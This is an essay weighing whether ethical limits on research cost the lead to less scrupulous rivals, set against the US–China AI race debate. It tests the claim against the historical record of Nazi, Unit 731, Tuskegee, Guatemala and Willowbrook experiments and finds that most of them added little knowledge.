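# Do ethical limits slow research at the frontier and hand the lead to less scrupulous rivals?

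## The claim and the premises it needs

Ethical limits on research are rules or commitments that forbid or delay something a researcher or developer could otherwise do. Some are laws, such as the requirement that patients consent to a medical trial. Others are promises a company makes about its own products. A common complaint is that whoever respects these limits works more slowly, and a rival who ignores them gets to the frontier first. The frontier is the most advanced capability anyone has reached in a field at a given time.

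People have made this complaint about ethical limits in medicine, genetics and weapons research. In the last few years it has also become a standard argument against regulating artificial intelligence, usually with China as the rival. Most of its clearest recent statements come from that debate.

### The argument as its advocates make it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the strongest versions of the claim in a 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. Opponents of American AI safety bills had argued that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us". Amodei, who supports safety rules, called that argument "absolutely correct".

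His reasoning went roughly like this. If the United States and China are level, each has economic and military reasons to keep going, and nothing stops either of them. American companies can hold back together because one law binds them all. No law binds both countries, so a country that holds back alone gets no restraint in return. Its rival may then build something unsafe, and may become strong enough to dominate it. This version is hard to dismiss because it rests on the same worry that led people to want the limit.

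*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The paper opposes the view, arguing that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too.

President Trump uses a shorter version. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei had called for a slower pace of AI development, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Some commentators agreed, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.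 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already told the US Senate in 2023 that one danger of regulation was that American industry would slow down while China or somebody else moved faster. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him alongside Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who said in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things because of regulation.

All these speakers have something at stake. Altman runs a company that the rules would bind. Trump sees AI as a boost to the American economy and was speaking less than two months before midterm elections. Jensen Huang, who also dismisses the risks, sells the chips that AI developers buy, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In 2025, Amodei was arguing for tighter chip export controls, which would hold back DeepSeek, a Chinese developer he had just added to his list of serious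 competitors.

But critics also saw a self-interested motive in his call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of trying to lock in an early lead through rules that would hold back newer firms. If self-interest can explain both positions, we can't use it to decide which one is right.

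The two camps are also closer than their slogans make them sound. Amodei's 2025 point was about slowing down alone, and he later proposed slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not get there first. Trump accepted some limits. At the end of September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

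### Critics who reject the race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy that follows from this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later". He thinks the policy rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that removing rules speeds up development, and that arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three, and says the policy survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

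His claim that leads are short-lived is plausible, given how quickly Chinese models have gained on American ones. His evidence that rules do not slow anyone down is weaker. He cites a US government pilot programme in which 67% of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their work, and a study of financial start-ups that raised 15% more money after entering a supervised testing scheme. Neither figure measures how quickly anyone reached a new capability.

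Arbel and Tokson (2026) raise a different objection in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that competition in AI isn't a race because it has no finish line. The space race had one in the Moon landing, whereas competition in AI continues, with small rewards for being temporarily ahead. They add that knowledge in the field leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

They allow one possible exception. If AI systems become good enough to improve themselves, a small lead might compound into a large one. In May 2026 they doubted this would happen fast enough to matter. By September, Amodei (2026) had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The exception therefore deserves more weight now than they gave it.

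The finish-line argument also has a gap. If the race has no finish line, leading is worth less, but it does not follow that a country can keep strict limits and stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having.

### Four kinds of limit

Ethical limits can apply to methods, subjects of study, use and release, or pace, and each kind imposes a different burden. Both sides tend to overlook these differences when they talk about "regulation" or "safety".

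A limit on methods rules out one way of getting an answer. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, requires the voluntary consent of anyone who takes part in a medical experiment. How much such a limit slows research depends on whether researchers have another way to reach the same answer. A limit on subjects of study rules out the question itself. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The researchers affected by a limit like this may have no other way to answer their question, but research in the rest of biology continues as before.

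Limits on use and release apply after a system has been built. In June 2026 the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the White House had to rely on export-control law because the country had no AI safety law. A company can lose customers and revenue under such a ban, but it keeps the capability it has built. Only a limit on pace, such as the cap Amodei proposed on the rate of AI progress, has delay as its whole purpose.

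Measuring how much one kind of limit has held back research therefore gives us very little evidence about the others. If historians showed that consent rules had held back medicine almost not at all, that would not help an AI company decide whether to delay a training run by six months. Proof that the delay would set the company back a long way would also not show that medicine lost anything by giving up experiments on prisoners. Release limits may even help the leader, because they keep rivals from getting hold of a product and copying it.

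### Four premises and how to test them

In its full form, the claim that ethics hands the lead to the unscrupulous needs four things to be true.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the limits yields knowledge that nobody could get otherwise | Sound findings from abusive experiments that ethical researchers had not made and could not soon have made | Unreliable data, or ethical researchers reaching the same findings at about the same time |
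| Regimes with fewer limits do better science | Less free countries outperforming freer ones of similar wealth and research spending | Freer countries doing better on the same comparison, or science declining under regimes that drop their limits |
| Limits slow those who keep them by enough to matter | Delays about as long as the leader's advantage, or a restricted field that moves abroad and stays there | Delays much shorter than the advantage, or researchers finding other routes at little cost |
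| Rivals do not bear comparable limits | Rivals routinely doing what the leader forbids itself | Rivals' own rules, for whatever reason, blocking or delaying the same work |

Each of these tests is easy to misapply. For abusive experiments, the relevant measure is added yield, meaning the valid knowledge they produced that ethical work had not produced and could not soon have produced. A scientist's later use of the results does not establish added yield, because a result can be true and useful even if ethical work had already produced it or could soon have done so.

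Comparing regimes is harder still, because a dictatorship may drop the rule on consent and also dismiss scientists for their politics or ancestry. If its science then does badly, the dismissals may be the cause, and if it does well, the cause may be money. We can separate these effects only in cases where one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

Measuring how much a limit slows people down requires estimating what they would have done without it. A country may fall behind in a field for reasons unrelated to its rules, and a company that delays a product for safety testing may also have been waiting for chips.

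Rivals' laws can be stricter or looser on paper than in practice. Abiri, who disputes the claim, cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes China's AI rules as "strategically lenient". That description supports Schmidt's side. But a rule can slow a developer down even if its purpose isn't humane. If a censorship review delays a Chinese model by a month, it sets the developer back as much as a month of safety testing would in California.

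Some versions of the claim do not need every premise. Someone can object to slowing AI development without believing that abusive experiments produce unique knowledge or that dictatorships are good at science. The objection requires only that the delay be long and that rivals not share it. The broader belief that ruthlessness itself is a scientific advantage depends heavily on the premises in the first two rows of the table, and even good evidence about AI delays would not support it.

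### Slower is not the same as overtaken

How much delay is "enough to matter" depends on three quantities. The lead is the time between when the leader reaches a capability and when the nearest rival does. The delay is how much later the leader gets there because of a limit. Follower dependence is the share of the leader's delay that also delays the rival, because the rival learns or copies from the leader.

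In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that making its systems safe and still be in front. If China's progress does not depend on America's, the lead shrinks from 24 months to 18. If America's delay also slows China by three months, the lead shrinks to 21 months, and if it slows China by the full six, the lead stays at 24. The leader falls behind only if its delay exceeds the rival's by more than the lead. With a lead of three months and an independent rival, the same six-month delay would leave the United States three months behind.

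This is why Amodei could call the argument about China correct and still want time for safety. It is also why he wanted export controls, which might lengthen the lead he hoped to use. His example assumes that the leader loses six months only once. A limit that added six months to every new generation of models would use up a two-year lead after four generations if the rival were fully independent.

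The leakiness Arbel and Tokson describe suggests that follower dependence is high. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but competitors learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. If OpenAI had waited, DeepSeek might have been later too, though how much later is unclear from one case, since DeepSeek may already have been working along the same lines. Amodei has conceded the general point from the leader's side, writing in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

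If rivals can copy quickly, the leader's delays slow them down too, but the lead is short to begin with and a small delay could use it up. A rival that catches up also has nothing left to copy and must do its own research, so it should depend less on the leader just when the leader most needs it to stay dependent. In some industries, rivals can copy little. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down.

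### What the race models assume

Formal models of technology races can look like evidence that safety slows development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential example, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

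If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety once μ is at least *en*. If *e* and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. These figures depend on the formula *c* − *s*, in which each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Armstrong and colleagues assumed this trade-off and did not test it against data. When μ is large, cutting corners gains a team very little, and when it is large enough, every team takes full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. We cannot learn the real value of μ from the model.

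One variant of the model supports the distinction between being slowed and being overtaken. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its advantage over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to complete safety. At maximum enmity, it uses its entire advantage for precautions and still comes first.

Later models often assume the same trade-off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the earlier model, explicitly assumes that higher safety is costly and slows development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster than those who follow them and also avoid a cost.

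In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the better system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the risk is low. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer stable, and a leader may move a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pause until either that research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can hold. The leader may give up its lead on purpose because it would lose more in a disaster. Secrecy makes such restraint harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

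In both this model and the 2013 one, rivals learn nothing from the leader. Both therefore set follower dependence at zero, the assumption that makes restraint look most disadvantageous.

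## What experiments on prisoners and captive patients produced

The first premise is that crossing ethical limits yields knowledge nobody could get otherwise. The strongest evidence for this should come from coerced research, meaning research on people who did not or could not freely consent, or research done by people forced to work. An experimenter who is willing to kill people can run trials that nobody else will.

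How much such an experiment added depends on whether the work was valid, whether the finding was new, and whether ethical work could have produced it, using animals, consenting volunteers, patients under treatment or the records of accidents. Often ethical work could have produced the finding, but later. If volunteers would have shown the same thing four years later, the abusive experiment saved four years. Whether it is right to use the results is a separate question.

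### The freezing experiments at Dachau

German airmen who came down in the North Sea during the Second World War often died of cold, some after a ship had picked them up. The air force wanted to know how long a man could last in the water, what clothing would help him and how to warm him afterwards. On 15 August 1942, with the backing of the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, three doctors began investigating these questions by experimenting on prisoners in the Dachau concentration camp. Ernst Holzlöhner, a professor at Kiel, and a colleague named Finke had experience of physiological research. The third doctor, Sigmund Rascher, had little such experience but was favoured by Himmler.

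Robert Pozos describes the experiments in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*. The doctors filled a metal-lined tank, two metres on each side, with iced water at 2.3 to 12°C. They put prisoners in it, many in flying gear with a life jacket, others naked, some under anaesthetic. As the prisoners cooled, the doctors took their temperatures, listened to their hearts through a special stethoscope and analysed their blood and urine. Then they compared ways of warming the survivors: hot baths, heated sleeping bags, a cradle of light bulbs, massage, blankets, drugs, and the bodies of women whom Rascher forced to lie beside the men.

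Nobody knows how many people the experimenters used. Leo Alexander, the US Army psychiatrist who analysed the captured records in 1945, counted 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Walter Neff, Rascher's assistant, estimated 280 to 300 victims and 80 to 90 deaths. Rascher continued alone after October 1942, which may explain some of the gap. A survivor whose testimony appears in *Witness to Barbarism* had heard from a nurse that only ten men out of 300 "could stand it", but this is hearsay. Without a count of the people treated and the people who died, nobody can work out how well any treatment worked.

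The doctors' main practical finding was that a bath at 40 to 50°C warmed people best. It also reversed the "afterdrop", the further fall in body temperature after someone leaves cold water. Body-to-body warming worked poorly, and blankets warmed people least. Drinking alcohol beforehand did not change how fast people cooled. The doctors also listed the body temperatures at which consciousness clouded (31°C), the heartbeat became irregular (about 30°C) and people died (24.2 to 25.7°C).

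Very little of this was new. A Russian scientist had reported the rapid rewarming of chilled animals in 1894. Georg August Weltz, who ran the air force's medical institute in Munich, rediscovered the method in guinea pigs before the cold-water experiments at Dachau began, and published his results. He said he had passed them to the navy, and by 1942 rapid rewarming was the standard treatment. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients* (Mydske and Thomassen, 2020) traces the first description of afterdrop back further, to James Currie, a physician of the late eighteenth century.

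The Dachau doctors could claim to have confirmed animal findings in humans. That had some value, because furry animals are an uncertain guide to how people lose heat, and Pozos found no papers from the 1930s on how humans respond to immersion in cold water. But he thinks the doctors could have learned most of the same things by cooling air force volunteers by 2 or 3°C, with no chance of killing them. F. Rein of Göttingen, a leading German physiologist of the time, heard the results at seminars and believed the human experiments had produced no significant new findings.

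The experiments also did not settle how to treat people with hypothermia. Alexander at first thought they had. In a passage reprinted in NOVA Online's *Holocaust on Trial*, he wrote that Rascher "appears to have settled the question" and urged American air-sea rescue services to adopt the hot bath at once. He later concluded that the results were undependable. Seventy-eight years after the Dachau experiments, Mydske and Thomassen searched for evidence that warming patients before they reach hospital does harm. They found only eight relevant publications, all of low quality and one by a surgeon on Napoleon's Russian campaign, so doctors still had no good answer.

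### Berger's charges, and the defence

Robert Berger, a Boston surgeon, examined the Dachau work in *Nazi Science*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Berger, 1990). He wrote that the doctors had no orderly protocol, used inadequate methods and carried out the experiments erratically. He also found inconsistencies, signs of falsified and perhaps invented data, and conclusions that the reported facts did not support. Readers can check much of this against other accounts of the experiments.

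The doctors varied the water temperature, the clothing, the use of anaesthetic and the condition of the prisoners. A planned experiment would have changed one of these and held most of the others steady. The doctors concluded that water at 2°C cooled people no faster than water at 12°C, which is hard to believe. Pozos reports that they attributed this to normal variation between individuals. Properly matched groups would have shown whether they were right.

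The methods had obvious gaps. The doctors couldn't take electrocardiograms in the water, and they couldn't measure blood pressure because the prisoners were too rigid and shivering too hard. The prisoners were also poor substitutes for pilots because, by the doctors' own account, emaciated people cooled faster.

The central results are inconsistent too. The doctors gave the fatal body temperature as 24.2 to 25.7°C, yet in a table of seven deaths that Pozos reproduces, every temperature is at or above the top of that range, and one is as high as 29.2°C. Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, recounts that Rascher told Himmler prisoners died in 53 to 100 minutes, while his own laboratory record, which Alexander inspected, showed 80 minutes to five or six hours. An air force would have learned almost nothing from those two ranges about how long to keep searching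 for a downed pilot.

Rascher certainly falsified data elsewhere. According to Distillations' *Leo Alexander's Unflinching Pursuit* (2020), he rigged the Dachau trial of Polygal, a substitute for penicillin that he claimed to have found. He injected infected pus deep into the legs of the untreated prisoners, but gave the treated ones less of it, closer to the surface. Colleagues exposed him. The Polygal fraud is a good reason to distrust anything that rests on his word alone, though it doesn't prove that he also faked the freezing data.

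The preference for hot baths was unsupported, though it may well be correct. At best, the doctors showed that a hot bath warms people quickly. To learn whether it saves more lives than blankets, someone would have to compare deaths between similar groups.

Pozos rejects much of this criticism. He points out that Rascher did not work alone and that Holzlöhner, listed first on the main report, was a trained scientist. Holzlöhner presented the findings to military doctors who needed them to be right. Pozos also argues that modern standards are unfair because physiologists in 1942 routinely published small series without statistics. Andrew Ivy assessed the data for the Nuremberg prosecutors and wrote in a book about the trial that the experiments had added nothing significant to medicine. In 1954, however, he told a cardiologist privately that they had "some very worthwhile results".

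Pozos's best evidence is that other measurements agree with the Dachau ones. American scientists compared the cooling curves with records of US pilots rescued from cold water, and the non-fatal part matched. Decades later, researchers working with volunteers and proper safeguards confirmed that body-to-body warming is ineffective and that alcohol doesn't change the rate of cooling. Given this agreement, I would not dismiss the Dachau data as pure invention. But the agreement also counts against the premise that ethical limits slow research, because accident records or volunteers could supply every result that others have confirmed.

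That leaves the fatal part of the curve, which no ethical researcher would repeat. Pozos never cooled volunteers below 35°C, and in the 1980s he wanted to republish the Dachau figures because they covered lower temperatures. John Hayward, a Canadian who tested survival suits, used the Dachau figures to estimate how long a suit would protect someone close to death. "There is no other and will be no other in an ethical world," he said of the data. According to Cohen, he trusted the curve because it was roughly straight, like the one at warmer temperatures. But in that case he could have extended the line from his own data and got much the same estimate.

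Hayward was also too pessimistic about other sources. From 1952, within ten years of the Dachau experiments, surgeons deliberately cooled patients to around 28°C for heart operations, which let doctors closely monitor the human heart at those temperatures. Doctors have also treated colder accident victims, such as Anna Bågenholm, a skier trapped under ice, whom a Norwegian hospital revived in 1999 after her body temperature had fallen to 13.7°C. Neither source reproduces a conscious person cooling towards death in the sea, which is about all the Dachau experiments could still add, and their figures on this come from starved prisoners and contradict each other.

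### Other experiments in the camps

The freezing experiments were a small part of the whole. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (2016), by Weindling and three fellow historians, documents at least 15,754 confirmed victims. The largest series of experiments concerned infectious disease. Claus Schilling, a respected malaria specialist, infected 1,091 confirmed victims at Dachau and tried combinations of drugs on them. He was also looking for a way to immunize people. The World Health Organization did not recommend a malaria vaccine for wide use until 2021, and that vaccine drew nothing from his work.

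The typhus trials at Buchenwald came closer to a usable design. Erwin Ding, an SS doctor, compared several vaccines in prisoners whom he then infected, and published the results in 1943. *Before thalidomide* recounts that a reviewer in *The Lancet* noticed Ding knew the exact day on which several hundred people had caught the disease, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Knowing the day of infection is an advantage in a vaccine trial, but Ding was comparing vaccines that other people had already developed. Armies could learn how well those worked by vaccinating soldiers and following them through an epidemic.

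Sometimes the experiments gave even their sponsors less than they wanted. Before the freezing experiments, Rascher and others had put Dachau prisoners in a low-pressure chamber to simulate bailing out at great height. Erich Hippke, head of the air force medical service, thanked Himmler warmly for the results in a letter now held among Harvard Law School's Nuremberg records. But he admitted in the same letter that the results allowed no conclusions yet about parachuting in practice, because the experimenters had left out the cold.

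### Unit 731 and the price of its data

Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit near Harbin, in occupied Manchuria, that worked on biological weapons from 1936 to 1945. According to Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, its doctors killed roughly 500 to 600 prisoners a year in experiments. The army burned almost all of the unit's records as the war ended, and no prisoners are known to have survived. The scientists were therefore the main source of information about their own work, and they used this to their advantage.

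American investigators stopped looking into the unit's crimes once its members began to hand over data. The Soviet Union tried twelve people at Khabarovsk in 1949, but the United States prosecuted none of the unit's doctors and paid some of them. In 2005 the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi reported finding American documents from July 1947 that recorded payments worth 150,000 to 200,000 yen. In August 1947 an interdepartmental committee in Washington judged the data far more important to national security than war crimes trials.

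The best contemporary evidence for the premise that ethical limits can keep one side from knowledge a crueller rival has comes from Edwin Hill, chief of basic sciences at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick), the US army's biological weapons centre. Hill went to Japan in late 1947 to interview the scientists. He wrote in his report that the evidence had "greatly supplemented and amplified" what was known, and that American laboratories could not have obtained it "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". He put the total cost at 250,000 yen and called it a pittance.

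Hill was not a disinterested judge, because he had just spent money on the data and was asking his superiors to spare the people who had supplied it. His colleague Norbert Fell, who had questioned the Japanese scientists earlier that year, gave a more mixed verdict. He found the United States well ahead in large-scale production, in the study of weather effects and in munitions, but thought the human data might prove invaluable alongside the Allies' animal data. The two Detrick men therefore agreed that the experiments on prisoners had yielded something. But by Fell's account, the unit had fallen behind in most of what a weapons programme needs, while the United States had gained its lead without using prisoners.

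Later historians have been harsher. Sheldon Harris, in *Factories of Death*, accepted the description of the experiments as "crude" and "ineffective" by Murray Sanders, the first American investigator, and rated the data as of minor significance at best. Till Bärnighausen judged that many of the experiments lacked scientific rigour, but he thought the data collection was reliable in the work on mustard gas, freezing and tuberculosis.

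Johnson disagrees with both of them. He objects that Harris merely adopted Sanders's opinion and never examined the rigour of the experiments himself. Johnson uses testimony from the Khabarovsk trial to argue that the unit's scientists formed hypotheses, tested them on prisoners and used the results in three missions in China. He also notes that Japan had a strong tradition in bacteriology. Kitasato Shibasaburō, one of the world's leading microbiologists, had worked with Robert Koch in Germany, so there is no reason to assume that the unit's staff were incompetent.

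I find Johnson's argument persuasive against the claim that the research was "crude", but weak as evidence that the data were valuable. He cites an American government definition of rigour that requires unbiased, well-controlled experiments, but then applies a looser test, a cycle of hypothesis, trial and further trial, which a badly controlled experiment can pass. His evidence comes from a Soviet court whose prosecutors wanted to show that the weapons programme was effective, and because the records were burned, nobody can check the testimony against the original measurements. The missions show that the unit acted on its results, but not that the results were correct or that nobody else had them.

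Research on consenting volunteers later provided some of the information that Hill said Americans could not obtain because of their scruples. From 1954 to 1973, the US Army's Operation Whitecoat exposed volunteers to treatable infections at Fort Detrick. About 2,300 soldiers took part, most of them Seventh-day Adventists who objected to carrying weapons. They signed consent forms, and none died in the studies. Their consent was not entirely free, since some feared being posted to a war zone if they refused, and the programme could not cover diseases that doctors had no way to treat. For treatable diseases, Unit 731 was about a decade ahead of the volunteer research. The United States renounced offensive work in this field in 1969.

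### Tuskegee and Guatemala

Doctors have also used captive or deceived people outside wartime dictatorships. Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, along with some 200 men who did not have it. Doctors told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", but they were watching the disease take its course. The study continued for 25 years after penicillin became the standard cure, until a newspaper story in 1972 forced the government to stop it.

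The Tuskegee study was meant to show what untreated syphilis does over a lifetime. Doctors in Oslo had already answered much of that question. Between 1891 and 1910, Caesar Boeck withheld the standard mercury treatments from nearly 2,000 patients because he thought they did more harm than good. A colleague published a follow-up in 1929, three years before the Tuskegee study began. The American doctors wanted to know whether the disease ran differently in Black patients, but they compromised their study from the start. They gave many of the men too little treatment to cure them, but enough that they no longer counted as untreated. Later, some of the men got antibiotics from other doctors. When men in the comparison group caught syphilis, the researchers moved them into the group with syphilis.

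The Tuskegee researchers published about a dozen papers over forty years. They reported that the infected men died earlier and had more heart disease, which was true but by then unsurprising. A government advisory panel appointed in 1972 called the study scientifically unsound and its results "disproportionately meager compared with known risks to human subjects involved".

The experiments in Guatemala produced even less. Between 1946 and 1948 John Cutler, a Public Health Service doctor who later worked on the Tuskegee study, led a team that deliberately exposed about 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid. He wanted to test whether a chemical wash or penicillin could prevent infection after exposure. A US presidential commission reported in *Ethically Impossible* (2011) that only about half of the people exposed had any recorded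 treatment.

Cutler never published the exposure experiments, so whatever he learned was of no use to other doctors. Hardly anyone knew about them until the historian Susan Reverby came across his papers in an archive in the 2000s. In 1943 and 1944, Cutler had worked on a similar study at a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, where the researchers explained the risks to prisoners and asked them to volunteer. The team gave up because it could not reliably infect men with gonorrhoea. Cutler ran into the same technical problem in Guatemala, where he experimented on people without their consent.

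### Willowbrook

Saul Krugman's hepatitis studies support the premise much more strongly. Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, was an overcrowded institution for children with intellectual disabilities, and most children who entered it caught hepatitis within a year or so. From 1956 Krugman, a paediatrician at New York University, deliberately infected some new arrivals with virus from other residents. He kept them in a separate, cleaner unit with its own staff. The children had no choice about taking part. Their parents signed consent forms, but for a time in the 1960s the school admitted new children only through Krugman's unit, so a family desperate for a place had little choice either.

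Unlike Rascher, Krugman was a capable scientist who used comparison groups and published openly. He had noticed that some children fell ill with hepatitis twice. In 1967 he and his colleagues reported taking blood from one boy during each of his two attacks and giving it to other children. Blood from the first attack caused an illness that appeared after about a month and spread easily by contact. Blood from the second caused one that appeared after six to fifteen weeks. Children who had recovered from the first infection were immune to it but could still catch the second. Doctors now call the two infections hepatitis A and hepatitis B.

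Krugman then heated diluted blood serum containing the hepatitis B virus until the virus could no longer infect, and injected the serum into children before exposing them to live virus. In 1971 he reported that it had protected about two thirds of them, wholly or in part. Nobody had shown before that people could be immunized against hepatitis B. In 1973, American researchers first saw the hepatitis A virus under an electron microscope, using samples from adult prison volunteers infected with Krugman's strain.

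Krugman's work was therefore valid, but it was less original than it sounds. During the Second World War, John Neefe and his colleagues in Philadelphia had infected volunteers, many of them conscientious objectors, and found in 1945 that having had one form of hepatitis did not protect people against the other. The British doctor F. O. MacCallum had proposed the names hepatitis A and B by 1947. Krugman gave much stronger evidence for the distinction and supplied other laboratories with well-characterized samples, but experiments on consenting adults had shown the essential point more than twenty years earlier.

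By 1967 a second line of research was also under way. Baruch Blumberg had found an unfamiliar protein in the blood of an Aboriginal Australian while studying inherited differences between populations. Within a few years he and others had linked it to hepatitis B. From about 1968 laboratories could use it to tell the two forms of hepatitis apart in a blood sample, without infecting anyone. Without Krugman's work at Willowbrook, doctors would probably have had a firm distinction a year or two later than they did.

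The vaccine is harder to judge. Blumberg and Irving Millman applied for a patent on a vaccine made from the same protein in 1969, before Krugman published his results with heated serum, so the idea did not depend on him. But he supplied the first proof that such a vaccine protected people. In 1975 two American teams showed that purified vaccines protected chimpanzees. Wolf Szmuness then tested one in 1,083 gay men in New York, who volunteered knowing that they were at high risk of catching hepatitis B in ordinary life. He reported in 1980 that it had cut infections by about 92%, and American regulators licensed it the following year.

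Going by these dates, Krugman's experiment on the Willowbrook children produced evidence of protection about four years before the chimpanzee studies and nine years before comparable evidence from consenting people. Without it, the vaccine would not necessarily have come that much later, because developers still had to purify the protein, prove it safe and run a large trial. The experiment removed none of those steps, though it may have persuaded some developers that the effort was worthwhile. I estimate that it brought the vaccine forward by between zero and four years, but I am not very confident in the upper figure.

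Krugman's defenders said that the children would have caught hepatitis anyway. If so, he could have learned a good deal by taking their blood at intervals as they caught it and freezing the samples until better tests arrived. He would not have known the exact date of exposure or controlled the dose, which matter when measuring incubation periods, but he could have done both with adult volunteers. Walter Reed had shown in 1900 that people will consent to frightening risks. For his yellow fever experiments in Cuba, he used written contracts, in English and Spanish, that set out the dangers. His own colleagues let infected mosquitoes bite them, and one, Jesse Lazear, died. The experiments established that mosquitoes carry the disease, which was about as important as any medical finding of the period.

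### Why the yield was so low

A competent researcher can treat people wrongly and still measure things correctly, as happened at Willowbrook. That case supports Pozos, who disagrees with some critics that bad ethics makes bad science almost by definition. But the cases suggest that coercion tends to bring particular faults with it, and that the worst programmes had several at once.

Captive subjects are often in poor health, and captivity itself can alter the results. In the cold-water experiments at Dachau, prisoners who no longer seemed to care whether they lived cooled much faster than those who fought to survive. A downed pilot hoping for rescue, the kind of person the experiments were meant to help, would presumably behave more like the second group. Starvation, previous injuries and repeated use of the same people also affect the results in ways researchers cannot correct for afterwards.

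An unlimited supply of people also removes the pressure to plan. A scientist who needs volunteers has to justify the number, explain the purpose and usually satisfy a sceptical colleague. Rascher needed only Himmler's permission. Disappointing Himmler was dangerous, and Cohen reports one theory that Rascher embellished his freezing results because Himmler had ordered him to produce some. No document shows whether he acted more from fear or ambition.

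Some of the experimenters were ambitious. Rascher rose quickly as a favourite of Himmler's, according to the Bavarian historical institute Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, and spent much of 1943 looking for a university that would give him a post. Kurt Heissmeyer, who infected prisoners, including twenty Jewish children, with tuberculosis, also wanted to advance his career, but a forensic expert who reviewed his experiments found him grossly ignorant of immunology and bacteriology. Able scientists had other ways to build a reputation. Hubertus Strughold, who directed an aviation medicine institute in Berlin, told Alexander that he had allowed human experiments only on volunteers from his own staff and students.

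Secrecy then kept mistakes from being found. The University of Marburg turned Rascher down because its professors were not allowed to read his thesis. Unit 731's scientists published some findings, but they called their human subjects "monkeys", so anyone who tried to repeat the work would have used the wrong species. Hippke seems to have understood the value of colleagues who can object. By Rascher's account, Hippke warned him that leaving the air force for the SS would expose him to scientific attack.

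Forced workers can also sabotage the work. At Buchenwald, the SS made a group of prisoners, including the Jewish bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck, produce typhus vaccine. The prisoners sent the SS large quantities of a worthless preparation and kept the small amount of effective vaccine for fellow prisoners. Their supervisor, Erwin Ding, the doctor who had published the vaccine trials, never found out.

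The Willowbrook experiments avoided most of these faults because Krugman worked much as an ordinary medical researcher would, with trained colleagues, controls and publication in leading journals. That is also why ethical researchers could match him so soon. The rest of his field was already pursuing the same questions by other means.

### The results nobody can count

All these judgements rest on the cases that left evidence, and many did not. The Germans destroyed the freezing laboratory before American troops reached Dachau, and we have the data only because Himmler kept copies and Allied soldiers found them in a cave. Cutler's papers survived because he gave them to a university. Without Himmler's copies, the freezing experiments would probably be only a rumour today, and nobody would be arguing over whether their results were any good.

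The missing records could bias the picture in either direction. People destroy evidence because it is incriminating, regardless of its scientific worth, so some valuable results may have burned at Harbin. Failures disappear at least as easily, since nobody has a reason to preserve or publish an experiment that taught them nothing. I think there are probably few hidden successes in medicine. A treatment that works is useful only when doctors know about it, and both the German and Japanese scientists had strong reasons after 1945 to offer their captors anything of value.

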